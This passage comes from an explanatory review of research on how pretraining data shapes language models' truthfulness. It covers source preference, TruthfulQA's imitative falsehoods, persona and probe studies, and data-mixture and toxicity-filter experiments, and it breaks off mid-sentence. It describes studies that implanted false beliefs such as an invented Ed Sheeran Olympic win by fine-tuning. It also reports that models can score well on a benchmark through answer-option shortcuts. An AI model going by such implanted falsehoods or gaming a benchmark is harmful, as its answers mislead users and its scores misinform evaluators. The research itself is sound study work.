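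The effect is moderate and uneven. A score of 60.7% means that the model preferred the newspaper version about six times out of ten, but it doesn't measure how strong the preference was each time. Birth dates account for much of the effect, with a score of 77.6% for newspapers over social media, while the other four facts averaged 56.5%. Pythia-6.9B, another open model, preferred newspapers much more strongly (77.3%), while two Chinese models tested on Chinese text scored 57.2% and 60.1%. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with size.

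This suggests that a claim in a forum post in a corpus influences a model somewhat less than the same claim in a news article. How much less is unknown, because Li, Cao and colleagues always used five biographies on each side and never tested, say, ten casual ones against five formal ones. They also fine-tuned an already trained model on imitations of social media text, which vary far less than real posts. Nobody has repeated the experiment by pretraining a model from scratch on conflicting documents.

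### Agreement with the majority

To explain why models prefer newspapers, Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that news reports agree with other text more often than novels do, and that models learn during pretraining to favour styles that tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this by trying to create a preference that no model could already have.

The researchers made up two groups of newspaper names, A and B, and began biographies of invented people with a phrase like "According to" and one of the names. For some of these people, they added more biographies without a source, most of which agreed with the group A biographies. For the rest, the training data contained only one biography from each group and no other text to support either one. After training, they tested the model on this second set of people.

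The model had almost no preference when the extra biographies were split evenly between A and B. When nine out of ten agreed with A, it favoured A's account of people it had no other evidence about. This preference grew over about ten passes through the data. It also appeared when the groups differed only in whether an issue number was above or below 1,000, so the model could use cues other than a familiar name.

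The same method could undo a preference from pretraining. When support was evenly split, the model no longer preferred newspapers to novels, and when nine out of ten extra biographies agreed with the novels, it preferred novels.

The people in these experiments were made up, so no claim about them was true or false. A source could gain credibility with the model only by agreeing with other text. If most of the corpus repeats a myth, a source that repeats it gains credibility and one that corrects it loses some. The model may then favour the first source's claims on other subjects.

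A careful source can still agree with the majority more often than a careless one if myths are a small part of what it covers. In a made-up example, a reference work and a forum each make 1,000 statements, 20 of which are about subjects where most documents are wrong. The reference work contradicts the majority on those 20 and agrees with it on the other 980, which is 98% agreement. The forum repeats all 20 myths but makes mistakes in 5% of its other statements, so it agrees with the majority on 951, or 95%. A blog that only debunks popular myths would agree with the majority much less often than either.

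### Reliable and unreliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how a model learns from that source's later statements. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training text included definitions that linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random six-character strings, which stood for two sources.

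In the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions from the reliable source matched the answers, while those from the unreliable source never did. For example, if the reliable source said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions from both sources, without any questions or answers. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases.

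The model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, did better on aliases that the reliable source had defined. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with different random strings. Because the strings had no meaning, the difference could only have come from how reliable each source had been in the first stage. It grew as the strings more consistently predicted whether a definition was right. It was also greater in larger models, and first noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

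When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from a third source it had never seen than on those from the reliable one, and the team couldn't explain why. The unreliable source came last or near the bottom in both kinds of test, so the evidence that models discount an unreliable source is a little stronger than the evidence that they give extra weight to a reliable one.

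Models can learn to discount a source marked by a random string, but plain warnings that a document is false had little effect in *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote documents containing false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded the text with several sentences stating that it was fabricated, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B on it. Averaged over six claims, the share of answers that treated the claim as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the warnings were left out.

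The model could understand the warnings, since it treated the claims as true in only 15.3% of answers when it read the same documents in a prompt. *Believe It or Not* (2025) similarly reports that models easily recognised a disclaimer when asked about it but still learned the false content in training. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim worked much better. Models trained on documents that said Sheeran did *not* win mostly learned the denial.

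The results may differ because training gave the model evidence about which of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' strings marked reliable text, but little evidence about what the warnings meant. In the experiment with strings, relying on the wrong source made the model less accurate on its training questions. Ordinary web text contains few documents with repeated notices that their own content is false, so a model has had little chance to learn that such a notice should change what it takes from the rest of the page. Mayne and colleagues find this plausible, but a small attempt to teach models the connection gave mixed or negative results. Source tags would therefore probably work as a remedy only if training also gave models evidence about which tags mark reliable text. The persona hypothesis, which assumes that models sort writers into more and less truthful groups, also has to account for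 the weak effect of warnings.

### Different errors and one shared error

All these experiments pit one version of a fact against one other. On the web, wrong answers to the same question can also disagree with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) studied how this affects learning by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

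The errors in one corpus were random, while those in the other all came from a single false rule for each type of problem. Correct and incorrect solutions appeared equally often and in the same format, so a model that only matched frequencies would split its probability equally between them.

The usual test of a model's preference compares the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution. With random errors, this test makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors and the model hasn't memorized which one it saw. It gives 0.50 to the correct solution and divides the other 0.50 evenly among the errors, at about 0.04 each. The correct solution is then 12 times as likely as any single error, even though the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as a right one. Adding more kinds of error raises the test score without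 making a correct answer more likely.

Krestnikov instead compares the correct solution with every error that his program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …].

A model that matches frequencies gets 50% on this measure, no matter how many kinds of error there are. The table shows both measures for the corpus with random errors, but only the share for the corpus with a consistent false rule.

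| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Consistent rule: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the pairwise test suggests a lead of 37 points over chance, but the real lead is 9 points. Against a consistent false rule, the model has no preference for the truth. The figures in the last column are just below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts get higher probabilities. For solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scores 49.3%.

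The very low shares for random errors in the smaller models don't show that these models favored incorrect solutions, because small models also give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training. On a related test, the smallest model gave correct solutions a share of only 64% even after training on error-free text. The upper rows could therefore hide a weak preference for correct solutions.

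The title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer presents as a finding. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text, and a consistent rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. In the first version of the paper, he argued that models favour the truth when it compresses better than the errors do. He had trained models on text with different numbers of competing false rules, and the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two. In the revised version, he measured the correct solution's share of the probability in the same models, and it went from 47.9% to 47.8%. The earlier rise had come entirely from dividing the wrong answers' probability between two rules.

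Krestnikov also tested a single false rule that needed more and more stored numbers, from 1 to 64. If compression were the cause, the model's preference for the truth should have grown as the false rule took more space to store. Instead, the correct solution's share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The starting value is an exception to the main result, because a rule with one stored number is as consistent as a false rule can be, yet the correct solution still did better than chance. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

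Predictability fits the results better than the amount of storage needed. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54 to 57% when errors were random and 43 to 45% when they followed a rule based on a single digit in the problem, which the model could learn to use. The lower share could mean that the model moved towards the errors, or just that it became less sure of the correct solution. Even with predictable errors, the correct solution had a higher probability than the particular error that the rule produced.

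Frequency also affects consistent and random errors differently. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When the rule supplied 80%, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible error. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution 20%, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

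### From arithmetic to popular myths

A popular myth resembles the consistent rule more than random errors, because the people who are wrong all give the same answer. In the example of 100 documents, 60 give one false answer and 40 give the true one, so the false answer is more likely. If the 60 were divided evenly among 12 false answers, each would have only 5 documents, and the true answer would be by far the most likely. This part of the argument relies only on counting, so it holds for a model of any size.

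The extra 9 points are much less certain to carry over. In arithmetic, the correct answers to thousands of problems follow from the same few rules, so a model that learns the rules can predict the correct answer even when its training text contradicts itself. Whether magnets relieve arthritis is an isolated fact that a model can't work out from any rule in the corpus, so the true answer may be no more predictable than a false one.

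Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs. So in natural text, too, models did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood. He could not calculate this share for random replacements because there were too many possible false paragraphs, so he draws no conclusion about them. He makes no claims about commercial models.

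Large models also have knowledge from outside the disputed documents, which his lacked. In the online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, its authors recall an unpublished test in which half of the documents said that a claim was true and the other half denied it within the sentence. The model, which had already learned who Ed Sheeran was, ended up hardly believing the most outlandish claims. A myth about fluoride or vaccines is less obviously absurd, and a model may have learned most of what it knows about the subject from documents that repeat the myth.

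## Do models learn what is true or what sounds true?

When most documents on a subject repeat the same myth, a model that predicts them well will repeat it too. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. They tested for imitative falsehoods with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and one asks what happens if you smash a mirror.

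### Are larger models less truthful?

An answer on TruthfulQA counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so a model can pass by replying "I have no comment". Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. Their best model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to avoid common myths, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. Of the model's answers, 21% were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

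The largest models were generally the least truthful in their families, although larger models do better on most language tasks. The proposed explanation is that scale reduces one kind of error and increases another. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643) because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough. A larger model that fits its training text more closely should make fewer such mistakes. But people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a closer fit also makes a model more likely to repeat this claim. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

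The table gives GPT-3's results with the default prompt, a short list of questions with correct answers.

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

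The last column hardly changes with model size. When the small models gave an informative answer, it was false about as often as the large model's. They scored higher on truthfulness mainly because more of their answers were true but uninformative. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers weren't an option. The largest GPT-Neo/J model (an open imitation of GPT-3) scored 12% lower on that version than the smallest.

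The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also made the largest GPT-3 look worse. They tested their first questions on that model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. On those 380, GPT-3's average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.28 at 175 billion.

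Two checks support the idea that the models were imitating human mistakes, not just failing on unusual questions. Rewording the questions changed the scores little. Changing one to three words to remove the misconception changed them a lot, and larger models did better on these edited questions. For example, GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies.

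### Later scores and criticism

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models. On the multiple-choice task, scores rose with size again among the largest versions of three of them: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Google DeepMind's Gopher and a model from Anthropic. The rise was so slow that, if it continued in a straight line, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a person, although the team expected faster progress in practice.

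The evidence on base models is mixed. InstructGPT had been through preference training, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had read a prompt asking for honesty. Without that extra training, Anthropic's model became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for scientific and other high-quality sources, became more truthful at the largest sizes. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up by Wei and others that found a U-shaped trend, in which truthfulness fell as models grew and then rose again. Truthfulness therefore doesn't always decline with size, and results from these early models can't show how the trend continues in the base models of 2026.

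A model can also score well on TruthfulQA by exploiting patterns in the answer options. In the original multiple-choice format, it could look for the odd one out or eliminate wrong options that paraphrased each other. The benchmark's makers released a version in 2025 with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) audits this version and thirteen other benchmarks with a simple classifier that uses only surface features of the answers, and shows that other classifiers can exploit the shortcuts it detects. One subset of 476 question pairs largely avoids the problem. The audit's classifier has an AUC of 0.528 on this subset, where AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5.

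Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions also assume something false, so "no" is often the right answer. A model that has learned to contradict the question will score well even if it has learned no new facts. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

### The persona hypothesis

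Joshi and colleagues propose that language models learn to recognise groups of writers, which they call personas, as well as which answers are most common. Truthful writers tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can use these features to infer what kind of writer produced the text it is continuing, and answer as that kind of writer would. If it only counted how many documents gave each answer, it would always give the majority's answer.

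In the example of 100 documents, a dry opening lowered the probability of the false answer from 0.60 to 0.14 because the corpus contained reference-style documents on the same question. A persona could go further by letting the model apply what it has learned about a group of writers to new subjects. If writers who are right about vaccines are usually right about the climate too, a correct sentence about vaccines should make a correct one about the climate more likely.

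The team first tested Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model. They gave it TruthfulQA questions and recorded its internal activity before it began to answer. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of this activity, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The best probe had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of about 65%. It performed at chance while the model was reading the general instruction and improved as the model read more of the question.

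So the question alone carries some information about whether the answer will be true. The probe also beat guessing within five of the six largest categories, so it didn't just detect the topic. Joshi and colleagues think it probably picked up the question's style or false assumptions, but it may instead have detected which questions are difficult for the model.

In the next test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are factually unrelated, so an answer about blood types and personality contains no information about global warming. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The last column covers 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, another benchmark.

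| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automated grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | BIG-bench, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (ordinary search questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on ordinary questions didn't help, so the gain on TruthfulQA came from something specific to its true answers. A quarter of the training examples worked as well as the full set, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out a behaviour the model already had. The gain also extended to whole categories that the team left out of training.

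On BIG-bench, training on true answers raised the score by 5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 10 points. Training on false answers lowered it by 24 points, so only the harmful effect is clear. The large gain on TruthfulQA may come partly from the model learning to reject the question's assumption.

Neither test shows where the behaviour came from, because Alpaca had already been through post-training. To investigate its origin, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by simulated writers. Each equation began with the writer's name and used a made-up symbol that had a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, a truthful writer would combine 3 and 2 to get 5, while an untruthful writer would get 1.

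In one corpus, two writers used the true meaning of every symbol at least 80% of the time, and two others did so at most 20% of the time. In another, each writer was truthful about different symbols, so no group was truthful in general. Probes predicted the truthfulness of answers better in models trained on the first corpus, and their results varied much less from run to run.

The team also introduced writers who used only three of the four symbols in training, then tested the model on the fourth. When the corpus had a truthful group, the model completed a consistently truthful writer's equations with true answers. Without such a group, it completed the same writer's equations with false answers, because the most similar other writer used the false meaning of the fourth symbol.

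Real writers are less consistent than the truthful group in this experiment. Members of a car forum may be right about brakes but wrong about vaccines, so the forum's style can be a poor guide to truth across subjects. The experiment also labelled each writer by name, whereas a model trained on web text must often infer the writer from the text itself. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that their true and false answers were equally easy to compute.

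### How a truth signal can form

Researchers using probes have also found that models often represent true and false statements in different regions of their internal activity. A single dividing plane can put "2 + 2 = 4" on one side and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how this separation could arise even when true and false text have the same style. They assume that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than average to write next that the Earth is flat.

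They trained small networks on sequences containing two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. In a share *ρ* of the sequences, both answers were correct. In the rest, random answers replaced them. A network that ignores the first answer can do no better than give the correct second answer a probability of about *ρ*. A network that checks the first answer can be almost certain of the second after a true one and spread its probability widely after a false one. With many possible answers, this check lowers the average loss on the second answer by

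−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*).

This equals 0.69 when half of the sequences are true and only 0.056 when 99% are. The signal still formed at 99%, but late. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and then gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 even after a false first answer. After about 7,500 batches, a probe suddenly became able to separate true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the network started to lower its confidence after a false answer.

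Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the simplest network does this. It compares the answer it has stored for a subject with the answer in the text. If the two match, their signals largely cancel, leaving less internal activity. The network then rescales its activity to a fixed size, which sharpens the next prediction.

The same development was more gradual in Pythia-6.9B. After 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model completed almost no factual statements correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true performed at about chance. After 10,000 steps, the model completed 55% correctly and the probe's AUC was 0.67. By the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83. The researchers found no evidence that rescaling created the signal in Pythia, so a large model may produce it in some other way.

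Their evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker than their evidence from experiments with networks. Annotators marked 2.1% of the events in 2,913 news articles as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. The resignation in "The minister did not resign" would be labeled false even if the sentence is true. The finding therefore suggests that denials cluster, but it doesn't show that false claims do.

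In this theory, "true" also means only the answer that the training text gives most often for a subject. If 60 of 100 documents repeat the same myth, a network of this kind would probably treat the myth as true and the correction as false. The signal could therefore help a model detect unusual claims but not popular falsehoods.

### Checkpoints that switch between truth and plausibility

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested Olmo 3 on popular falsehoods, using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different points in pretraining. The prompt contained obviously true or false claims marked as such, like the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge a less obvious claim.

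The examples in the prompt fit the rules "mark what is true" and "mark what sounds true" equally well, so only the test claims distinguish between the two rules. The test claims included 287 surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there) and 277 common misconceptions (frogs are reptiles). Wen and colleagues averaged the results over four random choices of prompt examples.

The checkpoints switched back and forth between plausibility and truth instead of moving steadily towards truth, and some later checkpoints did worse than earlier ones. The same happened in Apertus, another open model. A switch doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost a fact and relearned it, because it may have followed a different rule when given the same prompt. On the misconceptions, the model may also have followed the majority of its training documents, and this kind of test can't distinguish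 that from a preference for what sounds plausible.

The team made several checks to see whether the switches were just noise:

- On ten common benchmarks, the models' scores stayed stable while their results on the new tests swung.
- The swings remained when the team measured the gap in probability between the correct and incorrect answers, so small changes around a cutoff can't explain them.
- One further training step barely changed the answers, even with a large step size, so the swings weren't jitter from one step to the next.
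- Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The team did this on a different test, though, in which the answers in the prompt count upwards (1, 2, 3) and the model must do the arithmetic instead of continuing the count.

Larger models followed the deeper rule more often across the whole set of tests, but they had no advantage over small ones given the same computing power. The switches also rarely held across datasets. A checkpoint that did well on one often did badly on another, so it would be misleading to describe a whole model as being in a "truth mode" at some point in training.

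Wen and colleagues suspect that different ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining helps determine which one the model uses. They have some evidence for the role of data, but only from the arithmetic test. When they continued training a checkpoint on text that had favoured either counting or calculating in the original run, the model's behaviour moved in the intended direction. They did not run this experiment for truth and plausibility, so the idea that forum posts, news or any other kind of text pushes a model towards what sounds true is still a conjecture.

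### Representing truth and saying it

A model may represent whether a statement is true and still say something false. It may also answer truthfully when given a suitable prompt but not write like a truthful person by default. These claims need separate evidence.

A model that represents whether a statement is true may still not say what is true. When Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a linear probe of its middle and late layers separated simple true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Yet after two false statements, the probability the model gave to the correct completion of the next statement was only about 22% of what it was after two true statements. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern for true statements, the correct completion tended to become more likely again.

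Similarly, in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models, probes applied just before the answer could read out the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and the false one in 79 to 96%, whichever writer the equation named. They could read out the result of an unrelated calculation in less than 50% of cases. The models seem to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the named writer. If large models do the same, post-training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they output, without teaching them new facts. But neither experiment used popular myths, so neither shows that a model represents the truth on questions where most of its training documents are wrong.

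For the default voice, the best evidence here is still the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which Lin and colleagues tested with six different openings.

| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| Trivia with correct answers (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| No prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
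| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Professor who avoids myths | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

Every row used the same model, so its truthfulness depended heavily on which writer the prompt suggested. The conspiracy theorist prompt cut the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 18% to 11%. The professor prompt raised it only to 21%. Because that prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, it mainly replaced false answers with uninformative ones, so GPT-3 could evidently imitate a cautious writer much more easily than a well-informed one.

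The blog and chat prompts are the closest to the social web. GPT-3 was much more truthful with them than with the list of correct trivia answers, and its answers were somewhat more often both truthful and informative. An informal voice therefore did not make GPT-3 less truthful on these questions. Nor was it reliably truthful by default, since 71% of its answers were false when it had no prompt.

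## What do models gain and lose from forum and question-and-answer text?

To find out what forum text adds to a model, researchers have to change the training text and retrain, because a prompt can only change which voice a finished model imitates. Some have removed or added whole sources, and others have changed the proportions of different kinds of pages.

### Removing one source at a time

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In one experiment, they divided the 22 sources of The Pile into nine groups and trained a model without each group. They fine-tuned every model on one set of questions so that it learned the task, then tested it on 27 sets. The table shows the percentage change in scores relative to a model trained on all of The Pile.

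| Removed group | Share of tokens | Web questions | Common sense | Academic questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1% | −3.7 | −3.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| Code and maths, including Stack Exchange | 19% | −3.1 | −5.8 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts | 7% | −4.1 | −5.8 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| Medical papers | 15% | −3.0 | −5.9 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Books | 7% | −6.3 | −6.5 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
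| Common Crawl | 27% | −6.2 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −4.9 |

No row covers only forum text. The social group contains Hacker News and a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system, but also subtitles, company emails and proceedings of the European Parliament. Stack Exchange is grouped with GitHub code and a set of mathematics problems.

Removing the social group lowered scores on common-sense questions, but removing medical papers lowered them more, so the drop is weak evidence that conversation teaches everyday knowledge. All nine removals lowered scores on both web and common-sense questions. Every source may contribute something, or the model trained on everything may have scored unusually high on those questions. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance.

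Reddit users' votes selected the pages in the third row. Removing these pages, which made up 7% of the tokens, lowered performance by 1.4%, or about 0.2% per percentage point of text. The figure is nearly the same for Common Crawl (4.9/27 ≈ 0.18) and 0.4 for books. By this rough measure, pages with upvoted links were no more useful per token than Common Crawl pages. The comparison may understate their value, because Common Crawl covers many of the same subjects and could partly make up for their removal.

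### Filters for quality and toxicity

Longpre and colleagues also tested filters on C4. Their quality classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM model, scores text by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the data raised the models' average score on questions by about 2.5%. Removing the lowest-scoring 54% still left the average about 1% higher than without filtering. When they removed the highest-scoring 27% instead, the average fell by about 3%.

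The toxicity filter used Perspective, a classifier trained on forum comments that people had rated for insults, obscenity and threats. At its strictest setting, the filter left 61% of C4. The model trained on the remaining text produced 52% less toxic output, but it was also 5% worse at recognising toxic text and 2.7% worse at answering questions. The smaller corpus can't fully explain the loss on questions, because the quality filter raised scores while removing even more text. Removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 instead made the model slightly better at recognising toxic text and answering questions, but increased its toxic output by 16%.

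Filtering for quality raised the models' toxic output by 7 to 11% at every setting. In The Pile, more toxic documents had higher quality scores on average, because books contain a lot of strong language and sex. Removing books from The Pile reduced toxic output by 6%, while removing the social group changed it by less than 1%.

*OPT* (2022), the paper on Meta's open 175-billion-parameter model, reports that the model wrote toxic text more often than PaLM or the largest GPT-3. The model's developers suspected that unmoderated social media text in the corpus was the reason, which might seem to contradict the result above. They did not report a version trained without that text, so their explanation remains a guess. The Pile's social group can't be used to test it, because that group contains no Reddit comments.

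### Changing the mixture of web pages

Wettig and colleagues built a web classifier that separates forum pages from other formats. In their cleaned crawl corpus, comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. This suggests that the crawl can contain considerably more social-web text than the 2.9% of Dolma that comes from Reddit.

To estimate which formats help, the team trained 512 small models, each on a billion tokens with a different random mixture of formats. They then fitted a statistical model to predict a mixture's loss on two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. The table gives each format's percentage of the text.

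| Format | Original corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |

The mixture predicted to perform best on MMLU has three times as much question-and-answer text as the corpus and about the same amount of comment and discussion text. The mixture predicted to perform best on HellaSwag has about 40% less of both than the corpus. Whether a page counts as "high quality" can therefore depend on the benchmark.

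The individual weights are imprecise. For example, the compromise mixture has more question-and-answer text than the best mixture for either benchmark alone, though a compromise would normally fall between the two. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predictions are sensitive to noise and may not transfer to larger models.

They tested the compromise by training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. Compared with the original mixture, the MMLU score rose from 30.3 to 31.7, HellaSwag from 57.5 to 60.9, and the average over nine tasks from 51.6 to 53.4. Forums may account for little of this gain, because the share of question-and-answer pages in the mixture rose by only 2 percentage points, while the combined share of tutorials and academic writing rose by 31. The score on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, fell from 49.9 to 47.4. Losing comments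 and reviews might have caused this fall, but so might any other change to the mixture.

A developer's choice of forum pages may matter more than how many they keep. The DCLM classifier, whose training examples include popular Reddit answers, raised question-and-answer pages to 2.6% of the selected text and comment pages to 12.4%. When Wettig and colleagues matched its proportions of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each group, they reproduced only 35% of its average gain. Most of the gain therefore came from which pages the classifier chose within each group. The same procedure reproduced 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects pages for educational value and halves the share of comment pages.

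An earlier study at NVIDIA also found modest gains from changing the mixture of training data. Parmar and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 165 billion tokens from five crawl snapshots. Grouping pages by type, such as news or conversation, and setting sampling weights for each group raised the average score over six tasks from 56.8 to 57.3. Grouping by subject instead gave 57.5, and grouping by quality within each snapshot gave 57.9.

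Grouping by toxicity lowered the average score to 55.0 or less. Parmar and colleagues point out that well-written news about war or protests can be marked as toxic, so toxicity is a poor guide to a page's usefulness. Online communities had one of the highest shares of toxic pages. But the team changed the weights of all the groups together, so the scores don't show what a model would lose without text from those communities.

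### What the benchmarks measure

A model can score higher on these benchmarks without becoming more factually accurate. Many of the question sets that Longpre and colleagues used are reading tests, in which the model receives a passage containing the answer. A model can improve on them by getting better at finding that answer, even if it still repeats the same myths.

In HellaSwag, the correct answer is the most plausible continuation. Many of its items come from the how-to site WikiHow, which would explain why tutorials help so much. MMLU comes closer to testing knowledge, but most of its questions cover academic and professional subjects, where web pages seldom repeat popular misconceptions. A model's MMLU score could therefore rise even as the model became more likely to repeat misconceptions about other subjects, such as the claim that magnets cure arthritis.

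Wettig and colleagues chose their mixtures using a statistical model that predicted the loss on the correct answer, without comparing it with the loss on wrong answers. Suppose a change in the training mixture raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.10 to 0.15 and that of a popular wrong answer from 0.20 to 0.40. The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.90, so the new mixture looks better, even though the wrong answer's lead has grown from 0.10 to 0.25. The later tests of multiple-choice accuracy would reveal this only if the popular wrong answer were among the options.

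None of the main benchmarks in these three studies focuses on popular misconceptions, as TruthfulQA does. Wettig and colleagues note that their topic and format categories don't capture how many factual errors a page contains. These results can help a developer decide how much question-and-answer text to include for exam-style tasks, but they don't show whether that text makes the model more truthful.

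### Can toxic forum text make a model easier to control?

Removing toxic text from pretraining data makes a model less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether better recognition could make toxicity easier to suppress after pretraining. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to text from C4.

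Their explanation starts from how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The team measures a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*,

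where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if a direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.
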